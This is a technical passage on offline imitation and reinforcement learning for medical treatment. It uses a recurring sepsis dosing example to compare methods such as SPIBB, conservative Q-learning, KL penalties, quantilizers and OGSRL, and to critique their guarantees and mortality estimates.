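### Why survival is a poor label

A developer who wants to do better than averaging can try to give good demonstrations more weight than bad ones. The obvious label is whether the patient survived, and the obvious method is to clone only the treatment of survivors. In a given state, this changes the policy to

$$\pi(a\mid s,\text{survived})=\pi(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(\text{survived}\mid s,a)}{P(\text{survived}\mid s)}$$

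In the dosing example, the filter lowers the share of patients on the low dose from 30% to 28.7% and raises the share on the medium dose from 68% to 69.1%. Survival rises from 83.6% to 83.7%. The changes are small because most patients survive on either dose. The filter keeps 578 examples of the medium dose as good and discards 102 identical ones as bad.

Where frailty went unrecorded, the filter wrongly favours the dose that sturdier patients received. It also removes most of the examples from the most dangerous states. If 70% of patients in a state die, the filter discards 70% of the demonstrations from that state. It also judges every decision in a course of treatment by a single outcome, so a patient who dies after one bad decision and 17 good ones contributes 18 decisions marked as bad. Perera and colleagues criticise an earlier imitation method for treating everything done for survivors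 as beneficial and everything done for those who died as harmful.

### Scores from a reviewer

Better labels have to come from somewhere. Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, ask a reviewer for a confidence score, the probability that a recorded state-action pair came from an optimal policy. Judging an action can be easier than performing it, much as basketball fans can recognise a good play that they could never make. If $p(s,a)$ is the frequency of a pair in the records, $c(s,a)$ its score and $\alpha$ the average score, the optimal policy's pairs have the frequency

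$$p_{\text{opt}}(s,a)=\frac{c(s,a)\,p(s,a)}{\alpha}$$

The developer weights each example by its score. Suppose a reviewer in the dosing example gives the low dose a score of 0.2, the medium dose 0.9 and the high dose 0.5. The weighted clone then gives the medium dose to about 90% of patients, and 84.6% survive. If the reviewer shares the clinicians' misconceptions, the weights reinforce those misconceptions.

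Reviewers don't have to score every example. In Wu and colleagues' tests on simulated robots, 20% of the examples had scores. One of their two methods trains a classifier to predict the missing scores, and the other learns from scored and unscored examples together. Although only about a third of the demonstrations were optimal, both methods performed close to optimally on most tasks and tolerated random noise in the scores.

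However, those scores came from a classifier that had learned from the demonstrations, not from a person. A later comparison in *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations* (2023) used each demonstrator's known reward instead. Both methods also improve the policy by trial and error in a simulator. Perera and colleagues consider the scoring impractical in healthcare because a reliable judge of optimal treatment is hard to find.

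### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

Hospitals often do know who treated whom, and that can partly replace a reviewer. ILEED, a method from Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, uses no rewards, scores or simulator, only the identity of each demonstrator. It assumes that demonstrator $i$ follows the optimal policy $\pi^*$ to the extent of a skill $\rho_i(s)$ between 0 and 1, and otherwise acts at random:

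$$\pi_i(a\mid s)=\rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a\mid s)+\frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|\mathcal A|}$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of possible actions. Training searches for the policy and the skills that together make the records most probable. Because skill can depend on the state, the method can learn from one demonstrator in one situation and from another elsewhere.

In a simulated task with three parts, each demonstrator had mastered one part and acted almost at random in the other two. ILEED scored 0.70, and the best demonstrator scored 0.44. When the demonstrators acted well half the time outside their speciality, the best one scored 0.90 and ILEED scored 0.86, so the method helps most when demonstrators are bad in different ways. On a robot task with six human operators, ILEED succeeded in 66.4% of attempts on average, compared with 61.6% for the strongest ordinary clone. With all six operators' data,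 the two tied at 78%. ILEED also ranked five groups of chess players in the right order of strength from their endgame moves alone.

ILEED assumes that unskilled people act at random, which is its weak point in medicine. A physician with an outdated habit acts consistently. If most of the hospital shares the habit, ILEED will treat it as the optimal policy and rate the few who have dropped it as unskilled. It may also underrate a doctor who takes the hardest cases, if the record doesn't show what made them hard.

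Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, allow for bad behaviour that has a pattern. They assume that every demonstrator mixes one good pattern with one bad one in unknown proportions. They train a program to predict which demonstrator produced each state-action pair, and use the differences between demonstrators to separate the patterns. The records cannot show which pattern is good. If one doctor follows a certain pattern in 80% of decisions and another in 30%, the first is the better doctor only if that pattern is the good one. An expert therefore has to judge at least one example.

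In simulated control tasks, the method did about as well as training on the optimal demonstrations alone, even when good behaviour made up only 5–15% of each demonstrator's data. But its second stage uses the learned score as a reward to train the policy by trial and error in the environment, and a hospital could not allow trial and error on patients.

*Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no live practice. It starts from a small set of demonstrations known to be expert and a large set of mixed quality. It replaces the single score with a short written critique covering progress on the task, the quality of the action and how to correct it. Training penalises the policy when its action would make the expert's critique less likely. The method beat imitation and offline reinforcement learning baselines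 on eight simulated tasks, including parking a car and hammering a nail. For each task, the developers wrote rules that produced the critiques from measurements such as the distance to an object. A sepsis version would need similar rules, and clinicians would have to agree on them.

### Learning a reward from rankings

A reviewer who cannot score a course of treatment may still know which of two courses was better. T-REX, a method that Daniel Brown and colleagues introduced in 2019, learns a reward from such rankings. Like OSIL, it compares courses in pairs, but it learns rewards instead of costs. It fits them so that the better course in each pair tends to get the higher total. Reinforcement learning then searches for the policy with the highest learned reward, which may be better than any of the demonstrations. For example, if the higher-ranked games are those in which players got further,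 the search can favor a policy that gets further than any of them did.

D-REX, which Brown and colleagues published a year later, needs no reviewer. It fits a clone, adds more and more random noise to the clone's actions, and assumes that noisier versions are worse. The only outside information it uses is the belief that the clone is better than chance. Beliaev and colleagues point out that both methods need a simulation of the environment.

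In the dosing example, raw survival is lowest at the low dose, higher at the medium dose and highest at the high dose. A reward that rises with the dose fits this ranking perfectly, and a program that maximises it will recommend the very high dose, which no clinician gave. A reward that peaks at the high dose fits equally well, and the recorded rankings cannot show which reward is right. Extrapolation therefore gives up the safety argument for imitation, because it leads to treatments beyond those the clinicians gave.

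### Smart Imitator

Smart Imitator, from Perera and colleagues, brings several of these ideas to patients' records. They report 19,711 sepsis trajectories and 7,234 diabetes trajectories, from cohorts of 12,305 and 1,601 patients. Its first phase sorts treatments by quality:

1. A rule written with clinicians flags treatments that were followed by deterioration. In the better of the two sepsis versions, a treatment gets a point if the organ failure score rises in the next four-hour window, another if lactate rises to above 2, and a third if mean blood pressure falls below 65. The rule flags the treatment if it has more points than the average for patients in a similar condition.
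2. A clone of the flagged treatments becomes the "nonoptimal" policy.
3. An adversarial method trains the "optimal" policy. One network pushes it to resemble the unflagged treatments, and another pushes it away from the flagged ones.
4. An even mixture of the two supplies the examples for a "suboptimal" policy. Like D-REX, this step makes worse behaviour to order.

The second phase applies the three policies to a separate set of recorded patient states, producing three versions of every course. It learns a reward that ranks the versions in the right order, much as T-REX does, and then finds the policy that maximises this reward using reinforcement learning.

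| | Clinicians | Best competing method | Smart Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis: estimated mortality | 21.36% | 14.76% | 11.87% |
| Diabetes: estimated share with high blood sugar at the end of treatment | 73.57% | 66.35% | 58.22% |

The figures for the learned policies are estimates from old records, and no patient received the recommended treatment. The sepsis estimate rests on an effective sample of 860 treatment steps out of 37,915. All five competing methods have lower estimated mortality than the clinicians, although four of them score worse than the clinicians on Perera and colleagues' own measure of expected return. The mortality estimates may therefore be too low for all the learned policies, including the best one.

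Smart Imitator's outside information is its rule about deterioration. The rule applies to each decision separately, which is a real improvement on judging decisions by survival, and comparing similar patients removes some of the effect of severity. But a patient can get worse after the right treatment because the infection is advancing or the drug needs more than four hours to work. In a group whose average is below one point, a single sign of deterioration is enough to classify the treatment as bad.

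The second phase cannot correct such mistakes. The three versions of a course contain the same patient states, because the program changes only the treatments and does not predict how the patient would have responded to them. The ranking therefore shows only which treatments resemble those of the better-ranked policy, not which ones leave patients healthier. Perera and colleagues still found that the learned reward was higher for survivors than for patients who died. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about the treatments because survivors also tend to be less ill.

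Perera and colleagues' finished policy recommends vasopressors more heavily than clinicians do, and they cite clinical trials in support. The policy that Fang and colleagues trained on sepsis records with inferred limits seems to use them less heavily than clinicians do, since it never went above the bottom of the usual dose range. Both groups present these differences from clinicians as improvements.

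## Improving on clinicians while staying close to what they did

A policy that gives more or less vasopressor than clinicians do needs evidence for each departure. Unrestricted offline reinforcement learning tends to depart from clinicians where there is the least evidence. Most methods therefore limit how far the new policy may move from the recorded one, but they measure that distance differently and offer different guarantees.

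### Why the search picks rare treatments

Suppose the high dose in the dosing example really saves only 70% of patients, and its recorded survival rate of 18 out of 20 was due to luck. The clinicians' policy then saves 83.2% of patients (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.68 × 0.85 + 0.02 × 0.70). A program that picks the dose with the best recorded survival rate gives everyone the high dose and saves 70%.

Such luck is unusual in any one state, but a hospital's records contain many states. Suppose that every state has a dose with many records that saves 85% of patients and a rarer dose that saves 70%. The table shows the share of states in which the rarer dose looks better by chance.

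| Records of the rarer dose in each state | States in which it appears to save more than 85% |
|---|---|
| 2 | 49% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 10 | 15% |
| 20 | 3.5% |
| 50 | 0.7% |

The program takes the highest estimate in each state, so it collects the lucky cases, and the rarest doses supply most of them.

In a course of several decisions, the errors also spread. *Q-learning*, a standard method of reinforcement learning, estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of giving treatment $a$ in state $s$ by moving it towards

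$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ the next state and $\gamma$ the discount on later rewards. If one rare dose in $s'$ has an inflated estimate, every treatment that leads to $s'$ looks better than it is. A neural network also gives a value to treatments that have no records at all, and that value can be far too high. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this *extrapolation error*. A program that could experiment would try the overrated treatment, see a poor result and lower its estimate. With a fixed set of records, it never gets that correction.

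Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simulated hopping robot. They trained two programs with the same algorithm on the same data, but only one controlled the robot, and the other did much worse in every trial. When they trained a program on a million steps from an expert, it soon began to choose actions the expert would not have taken, and its value estimates diverged.

### Excluding treatments with few records

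The remedy that Fujimoto and colleagues propose is *batch-constrained Q-learning*. It changes one detail of the update, so that the maximum covers only treatments that the records $\mathcal{B}$ contain for that state:

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'\,:\,(s',a')\in\mathcal{B}}Q(s',a')$$

This method provably finds the best policy that uses only recorded state-action pairs. The policy is at least as good as the recorded one from any state in the records, provided that the records contain complete courses of treatment and that the same treatment in the same state always has the same result. The second condition means that a single record is enough to show what a treatment does in that state.

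Patients do not meet this condition. In the dosing example, the rule excludes the very high dose but keeps the high one, so the program still saves only 70%. A developer also has to require a minimum number of records for each dose. With a minimum of 50, only the low and medium doses remain, so the program gives everyone the medium dose and saves 85%.

When states and actions are continuous, few state-action pairs repeat exactly. The full version of the method therefore trains a model to generate candidate actions that resemble the recorded ones, and picks the candidate with the highest estimated value. With one candidate and no adjustment, it behaves like cloning, and with unlimited candidates it approaches ordinary Q-learning. On simulated robots, it was the only method tested that matched or beat the recorded policy in every task, including one where the demonstrator acted at random 30%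 of the time. Cloning was best when the records came from an expert. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports that existing offline methods also did worse than the policy that produced the data in Atari games, and that a version of batch-constrained Q-learning for discrete actions beat them all.

### Copying clinicians where the records are thin

Excluding a rare treatment means that no patient gets it, including those for whom clinicians had a good reason to choose it. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, keep it at the frequency that clinicians gave it. Their method, SPIBB, follows the rule

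$$\pi(a\mid s)=\pi_B(a\mid s)\quad\text{whenever}\quad N(s,a)<N_{\min}$$

where $\pi_B$ is the clinicians' policy, $N(s,a)$ the number of records of the pair, and $N_{\min}$ a minimum that the developer chooses. All the remaining probability goes to the well-recorded treatment with the highest estimated value. In the dosing example with a minimum of 50, 2% of patients still get the high dose and the other 98% get the medium one, so 84.7% survive.

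SPIBB comes with a theorem that guarantees safe policy improvement. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy falls short of the clinicians' by no more than

$$\zeta=\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_{\min}}\log\frac{2|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|2^{|\mathcal S|}}{\delta}}-\big(\hat V(\pi)-\hat V(\pi_B)\big)$$

Here $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward, $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and treatments, and $\hat V$ is a value estimated from the records. The first term allows for errors in the estimates, and the term in brackets is the estimated improvement. Earlier results of this kind required enough records of every state-treatment pair, but SPIBB requires them only for the pairs whose probabilities it changes, so a developer can choose $N_{\min}$ to suit the data.

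The guarantee is far too loose to use as a numerical bound. For one decision among four doses, with 95% confidence and a minimum of 50 records per dose, the error term is 1.9, even though the worst possible loss is 1. Reducing the error term to 0.05 would take about 74,000 records of each dose. With 750 states, 25 treatments and a discount factor of 0.99, it would take about 68 billion records of each state-treatment pair. The theorem shows which quantities matter, but the evidence for using SPIBB with a small minimum comes from experiments.

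Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on small simulated tasks where they could calculate each policy's true value, and repeated the tests 100,000 times with fresh data. On a grid of 25 squares, unrestricted learning improved on the recorded policy on average but fairly often produced a disastrous one, even with large datasets, because the recorded policy had taken some actions only once or twice. In the worst 1% of runs, SPIBB did at least as well as the recorded policy, except that it did slightly worse when the minimum count was low and there were only 10 recorded courses. Its advantage was greatest when the recorded policy was already good. When that policy was bad and the dataset was small, SPIBB was too cautious, and unrestricted learning did better.

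A variant lets the program lower the probability of a rarely recorded treatment but not raise it. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) explains that this removes rare treatments that look worse than the alternatives, whereas the original rule keeps them whatever their estimated value. The theorem does not apply to the variant, which was still usually safer in Laroche and colleagues' tests. One exception was data from a policy that acted at random. The variant helps when actions are rare because they are bad, which is not so when they are chosen at random.

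Both versions assume that the developer knows the recorded policy, so a hospital that estimates it with a clone inherits the clone's errors.

### Lowering values and penalising distance

A developer can also leave every treatment available but lower the estimates of those with little data. *Conservative Q-learning* does this while it trains the value estimates. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, analyse a simpler relative that subtracts an explicit penalty $b(s,a)$ from the reward:

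$$\hat Q(s,a)\leftarrow \hat r(s,a)-b(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}\hat Q(s',a')$$

where $\hat r$ and $\hat P$ are the average reward and the frequencies of the next states in the records. For a single decision with $n$ records, their penalty reduces to

$$b=\sqrt{\frac{\hat r\,\iota}{n}}+\frac{\iota}{n}$$

The factor $\iota$ grows slowly with the size of the problem. With $\iota=1$, the penalty lowers the estimate for the low dose from 0.80 to 0.75, for the medium dose from 0.85 to 0.81, and for the high dose from 0.90 to 0.64. The program then chooses the medium dose and saves 85% of patients.

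Kumar and colleagues bound how far the resulting policy falls short of the best possible one. If the total reward of a course is at most 1, the shortfall is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^*|\mathcal S|H}{N}}+\frac{C^*|\mathcal S|H}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of recorded decisions and $H=1/(1-\gamma)$ plays the part of the horizon. $C^*$ measures how well the records cover the best policy: it is the largest ratio between how often that policy visits a state-action pair and how often the pair occurs in the records. In the dosing example, $C^*$ is about 1.5 if the medium dose is best, since clinicians gave it to 68% of patients. It would be 50 if the high dose were best. If the very high dose were best, it would be infinite, and the bound would promise nothing.

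Another approach penalises the new policy for its KL divergence from the clinicians' policy. In each state, the program maximises

$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\hat Q(s,a)-\tau\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_B(a\mid s)}$$

and the solution is

$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto\pi_B(a\mid s)\,e^{\hat Q(s,a)/\tau}$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. As $\tau$ falls, the policy moves away from the clinicians' own and toward always choosing the treatment with the highest estimate. At $\tau = 0.05$, the policy gives the low dose to 13% of patients, the medium dose to 80% and the high dose to 6%, and about 83.4% survive.

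Because the clinicians' policy has a divergence of zero from itself, the solution always has an estimated value at least as high as theirs. This guarantee doesn't extend to patients' actual outcomes. In the example, estimated survival rises by 1.1 percentage points, but true survival rises by only 0.2. The divergence also limits harms that the reward omits. It is about 0.10 here, and by a standard inequality no event's probability can rise by more than $\sqrt{0.10/2}$, or about 23 percentage points, which is almost no protection against a rare disaster.

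The penalty performs poorly here because it depends only on the proportion of patients to whom clinicians gave a dose, so a dose given to 2% of patients gets the same penalty whether 20 patients received it or 20,000. The penalty also depends on the order of the two policies, and in the order used here it is infinite for a treatment that clinicians never gave. But if the developer replaces the clinicians' policy with a clone that gives the very high dose a 1% probability, and a network wrongly estimates that the dose saves 95% of patients, the new policy would give it to about 8% of patients.

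### Quantilizers

All these methods start from a reward, and harms that the reward omits can grow as the program improves its score. Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer* to address this problem. It starts with a baseline probability for each action and ranks the actions by estimated value. It then keeps the top-ranked actions that together hold a fraction $q$ of the baseline probability, and picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. The baseline could be how likely a human is to take each action, according to *New paper* (2015), an announcement of Taylor's work by MIRI, the AI safety institute where she worked.

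The guarantee takes two steps to derive. Within the top fraction, each action's probability rises by a factor of $1/q$, and every other action's falls to zero, so $\pi_q(a)\le\pi_B(a)/q$. If each action has a hidden cost $c(a)$ that is never negative, it follows that

$$\mathbb E_{\pi_q}[c]=\sum_a\pi_q(a)c(a)\le\frac1q\sum_a\pi_B(a)c(a)=\frac1q\,\mathbb E_{\pi_B}[c]$$

With $q=0.1$, expected harm is at most 10 times the clinicians', even for harms nobody anticipated. Taylor also proved that, among policies that respect this limit for every possible cost, the quantilizer has the highest estimated value. SPIBB and a minimum record count allow larger increases in harm. With 1,000 records and a minimum of 50, a policy could give nearly all patients a dose that clinicians gave to 5% of them, and a harm specific to that dose could become about 20 times as frequent.

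In the dosing example, the high dose makes up 2 percentage points of the top 10%, and the medium dose makes up the other 8. The quantilizer gives the high dose to 20% of patients and the medium dose to 80%, and 82% survive, fewer than under the clinicians. Any $q$ below about 0.17 does worse than the clinicians. With the best $q$, 0.7, the quantilizer excludes only the low dose and 84.6% survive.

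*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee fails if the reward omits benefits of unlimited size as well as costs. Clinicians' choices might then be acceptable on average only because some hidden benefits offset hidden harms, and a quantilizer could keep the harmful choices and drop the beneficial ones. In that case, only exact imitation has a guarantee. If hidden losses have a known limit, *When to use quantilization* argues that either full optimisation or plain imitation gives a better guarantee than quantilization, depending on how large the losses are.

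Carey built quantilizers by cloning only the highest-scoring demonstrations, and tested them in three simulated games where the stated reward differed from the real goal. They did better on the real goal than reinforcement learning in all three games, but only one quantilizer, in one game, clearly beat ordinary cloning. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than cloning. One of those two was pinball, the only game where the guarantee applied.

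MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers work poorly for repeated decisions. If a program applies $q=0.1$ separately at 18 decisions, the limit on harm grows from 10 times the clinicians' harm to $10^{18}$ times. Keeping the limit at 10 times for the whole course would require a $q$ of about 0.88 at each decision, which leaves little room to improve on the clinicians. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm for computing the policy.

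### The methods on the same table

| Method | Low dose | Medium dose | High dose | True survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 30% | 68% | 2% | 83.2% |
| Highest recorded rate | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70.0% |
| Minimum of 50 records | 0% | 100% | 0% | 85.0% |
| SPIBB, minimum of 50 | 0% | 98% | 2% | 84.7% |
| Value penalty, $\iota=1$ | 0% | 100% | 0% | 85.0% |
| KL penalty, temperature 0.05 | 13% | 80% | 6% | 83.4% |
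| Quantilizer, $q=0.1$ | 0% | 80% | 20% | 82.0% |

The ranking depends on the example. The methods that count records do well here because the misleading dose has few records. If the high dose had really saved 90% of patients, the same caution would have lowered survival by up to five percentage points.

Always taking the clone's most common choice also gives 85%, so offline learning is worth the extra complexity only when that choice is not the best one. Suppose the low dose had saved 90% of its 300 patients. A minimum count, SPIBB and the value penalty would all have selected it, while the clone would have stayed with the medium dose.

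No method in the table gives anyone the very high dose, which the clinicians never used. A minimum count excludes it, and SPIBB copies the clinicians' probability of zero. The KL penalty multiplies that probability by a finite number, which leaves it at zero, and a quantilizer has no baseline probability to increase. The value penalty treats the dose as if it had one uninformative record and no reward, which puts its value at −1. If the dose would save 95% of patients, survival under each of these policies would be at least ten percentage points lower than it could be, and more records of the same kind would not change that.

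### When offline learning should beat cloning

Kumar and colleagues ask when it is worth using offline learning to find a better policy if the demonstrations are already good. They prove that offline learning cannot improve on cloning when the records come from a perfect expert and the task has no helpful structure. Both methods fail in states missing from the records, and rewards from other states do not show what to do there.

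Offline learning has an advantage over cloning if few states are *critical*. In the other states, many actions are nearly as good as the best. For example, a robot can approach an object along many paths, but it must close its gripper correctly. A clone is trained to reproduce the expert's choices everywhere, whereas a program that uses rewards only needs to find one of the good actions. In a simplified setting where the records cover all state-action pairs, Kumar and colleagues prove that an offline method can do at least as well as cloning if a course contains about one critical decision on average. Offline learning can also do better when new cases start in different states from the recorded ones, or when it can combine good parts of several mediocre courses.

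Noisy demonstrations can be more useful than expert ones, because they show what happens after a mistake and how to recover. The table gives success rates from three of the simulated robot tasks, with datasets of equal size.

| Task | Clone of the expert | Offline learning, untuned | Offline learning, tuned | Offline learning from noisy demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer and grasp an object | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
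| Close one drawer, open another and grasp | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Move an object, open a drawer and grasp | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

The method was conservative Q-learning. Tuning it used no new trials but made a large difference. Without tuning, offline learning was generally no better than cloning. Even with tuning, conservative Q-learning did worse than cloning on a door-opening task (79.1% against 86.3%).

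The experiments are better evidence than the theory. Kumar and colleagues derive an error bound that grows with $\sqrt H$ for offline learning from noisy data, compared with $H$ for cloning expert data. But they assume a total reward of at most 1, so for long courses a bound of order $\sqrt H$ exceeds the largest possible loss unless the omitted constants are small. In their cloning bound, $|\mathcal S|H/N$, $N$ is the number of recorded decisions. If longer courses supply proportionally more decisions, the bound depends on the number of courses but not on their length, which agrees with the analysis by Foster and colleagues.

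Clinical treatment meets some of the favourable conditions. Survival is a single reward at the end, clinicians vary in their choices, and many decisions for stable patients may not be critical. But clinicians' choices may vary because of hidden confounders, whereas the noise in the robot data came from a program whose variation did not depend on any hidden factor.

### Offering clinicians several treatments

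If several treatments are about equally good for survival, recommending only one discards useful information, because a clinician may know that a patient tolerates one drug badly or prefers a less invasive option. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020) therefore develops policies that recommend a set of treatments and leave the choice to the clinician.

They judge each set by its worst member, assuming that the clinician may also pick the worst recommended treatment at every later step:

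$$V^\pi(s)=\min_{a\in\pi(s)}Q^\pi(s,a)$$

A treatment belongs to the set if $Q^\pi(s,a)\ge(1-\kappa)V^*(s)$, where $V^*(s)$ is the best achievable value and $\kappa$ is the accepted relative loss. In the dosing example with a minimum of 50 records, setting $\kappa$ to 5% requires a survival rate of at least 80.75%, so the program recommends only the medium dose. Setting $\kappa$ to 6% lowers the required rate to 79.9%, which adds the low dose to the set.

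The assumption about later steps prevents small losses from adding up unnoticed. Tang and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds a set that meets the limit if rewards are never negative and no patient can return to an earlier state. Their clinical test met neither condition, because death had a negative reward and patients could return to earlier states.

That test used the records of 20,940 sepsis patients, with 750 patient states and 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The program could choose only treatments recorded at least five times in the patient's state. At $\kappa=5\%$, half of the states had more than one recommended treatment, and healthier patients had more options on average. On a scale from −100 (everyone dies) to 100 (everyone survives), the clinicians scored 73. The estimated score was about 92 for the best single treatments and 84 to 90 for the sets, depending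 on the estimation method.

A score of 92 would mean roughly two thirds fewer deaths, and it is hard to believe that adjusting two treatments could achieve that. Requiring at least five records is also weak protection against chance, because a treatment that saves 70% of patients will save all of its first five about 17% of the time. For some patients, the program rated very high doses of both fluid and vasopressor as nearly equivalent to no treatment. Tang and colleagues suggest that these patients were so ill that neither choice made much difference. But too few records, or differences in severity that the records don't capture, could produce the same result, so finding both options in the same set does not prove that they are interchangeable.

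In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) show clinicians three ranges of doses: those the program accepts, those it rejects and those with no records. They repeatedly resampled the records to measure the uncertainty of each estimate, and the program rejected a dose only if there was 99% confidence that it was worse than the recommended one. The program still rejected 69.9% of the treatments that clinicians had given. Adding a reward for short-term improvement lowered this to 64.0%.

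Confidence intervals of this kind account for limited data, but not for the fact that sicker patients received more treatment. Liu and colleagues found that this biased their programs against aggressive treatment, especially when a single state included both patients in shock and patients who were not. They reduced the bias by grouping patients by measurements related to both treatment and outcome.

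### Restricting states as well as treatments

A policy can choose a familiar treatment at every step and still lead patients into unfamiliar states. If clinicians sometimes gave a large volume of fluid but almost never repeated it for 24 hours, a rule that checks each treatment separately may allow the repetition. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, limit both states and treatments with a method called OGSRL:

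1. Train a classifier, the *guardian*, to mark each state-treatment pair as familiar (0) or unfamiliar (1).
2. Use the records to build a model that predicts the patient's next state.
3. Search for the policy with the highest predicted reward, subject to a limit on how often patients enter unfamiliar territory and to separate limits on medical harms.

In symbols, the search is

$$\max_\pi V_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_g(\pi)\le\bar c_g,\quad V_{c_j}(\pi)\le\bar c_j$$

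where $V_r$ is the predicted total reward, $V_g$ the expected discounted number of unfamiliar pairs, and $V_{c_j}$ the expected total of harm $j$. The method can therefore forbid treatment that clinicians gave often if it breaks a medical limit. Fatemi and colleagues' limits on treatments that lead to medical dead-ends could serve as further constraints.

Yan and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a policy that satisfies the constraints stays in the familiar area for a chosen number of steps. If the developer also tightens the medical limits to allow for model errors, the policy respects the original limits and performs nearly as well as the best policy that does. The proofs assume that the data are smoothly distributed and not very sparse anywhere in the familiar area, which Yan and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. They also assume that the state contains what matters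 for the patient's future, so hidden confounders remain a problem.

One condition in the theory looks too easy to satisfy. The required number of records is

$$N>\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2(\alpha_c-\alpha)}}$$

where $\alpha_c-\alpha$ is a margin for error in the classifier. With 95% confidence and a margin of 0.01, 13 records would be enough to map familiar combinations of 13 measurements and two doses. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tool for such problems, would put the square on the margin instead and require about 15,000. The theorem also concerns a classifier built from polynomials, whereas the experiments used a kernel-based one, which judges familiarity by closeness to recorded examples.

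The experiments covered 18,923 intensive care stays by patients with sepsis. A lower organ failure score gave a higher reward, and the medical limits applied to oxygen saturation below 92% and urine output below 0.5 ml per kilogram per hour. The table compares some of the policies.

| Policy | Agreement with clinicians | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | | 6.32% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 78.9% | 4.86% |
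| Conservative Q-learning with guardian | 90.9% | 5.53% |
| Model-based search with medical limits | 0.004% | none given |
| Model-based search with medical limits and guardian (OGSRL) | 54.9% | 1.38% |

The model-based search shows most clearly why a restriction is necessary. Without the guardian, its treatments almost never matched the clinicians', and its fluid doses changed from step to step about 76 times as much as theirs. It had found treatments that worked in the model but for which the model had no data. With the guardian, its dose changes were almost the same size as the clinicians'. The guardian also brought the conservative Q-learning policy closer to what clinicians did, but reduced its estimated benefit.

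The mortality figures are less convincing. A fall from 6.32% to 1.38% would mean that better doses of fluid and vasopressor could prevent almost four in five deaths. In Tang and colleagues' cohort from the same database, 13.8% of patients died in hospital, so even the clinicians' 6.32% is hard to interpret as an actual death rate. The results do support the narrower finding that limiting a model-based policy's visits to unfamiliar states keeps it from exploiting errors in its model.

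### Setting the restriction

A developer has to choose a minimum count, a penalty, a temperature or a value of $q$, and the theorems are of little practical help. The minimum count can be based on the size of the mistake it should prevent. Reliably distinguishing a dose that saves 70% of patients from one that saves 85% takes about 120 patients on each dose, and distinguishing 80% from 85% takes about 900. The developer should count patients, not time windows, because 20 windows from one patient provide much less evidence than one window from each of 20 patients.

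The dosing example shows what happens at the extremes:

| Minimum number of records | Survival when excluding rare doses | Survival with SPIBB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 50 | 85.0% | 84.7% |
| 500 | 85.0% | 83.2% |

With a minimum of 10, the misleading high dose passes the test. With a minimum of 500, SPIBB may change only one dose, so it reproduces the clinicians' policy. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* uses 10 as the best compromise in its experiments, but those were simulations, and the right minimum depends on how much outcomes vary.

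The safe minimum also depends on whether the developer judges a policy by its average results or its worst ones. Laroche and colleagues tested a version of SPIBB with a neural network on a simulated helicopter. Without a minimum, the program did much worse than the recorded policy. A minimum of 1 was enough to improve the average, but improving the worst 10% of runs took a minimum of 8. A hospital gets only one set of records, so it should care about the bad runs. It can simulate other runs by resampling its patients many times, training a policy on each sample and checking whether the recommendations change.

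If a restriction is too loose, the policy often favours treatments with few records, disagrees with clinicians in most states or makes abrupt changes in dose. Its estimated values may also keep rising during training, or exceed what any treatment could achieve. Liu and colleagues' 69.9% rejection rate may also be a sign that the restriction is too loose, though a higher minimum might not help if the cause is hidden severity.

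If the constraint is too tight, the policy is almost indistinguishable from the clone, and adding records of well-tested treatments barely changes it. A penalty on values can also distort the policy. Laroche and colleagues tested a method that subtracts a penalty from the reward for rarely recorded actions. At a setting of 0.003, it worked very well on average. At 0.002 it behaved like unrestricted learning, and at 0.004 the program stayed in the middle of the grid, where it had the most data, instead of heading for the goal. A similar policy in a hospital would keep patients on the best-documented treatment whether or not they improved.

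Agreement with clinicians is useful for spotting such problems but is a poor target, because a policy that copied clinicians perfectly would score highest without improving on their decisions. Keeping a policy close to a learned model of clinicians' behavior can also fail to protect patients in situations missing from that model's training data. Where a policy departs from clinicians' choices, the developer can list the states involved, the number of patients behind each recommendation and the difference in their outcomes. The developer can then ask clinicians whether they had a reason for their choice that the records omit.

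## Asking a clinician instead of experimenting

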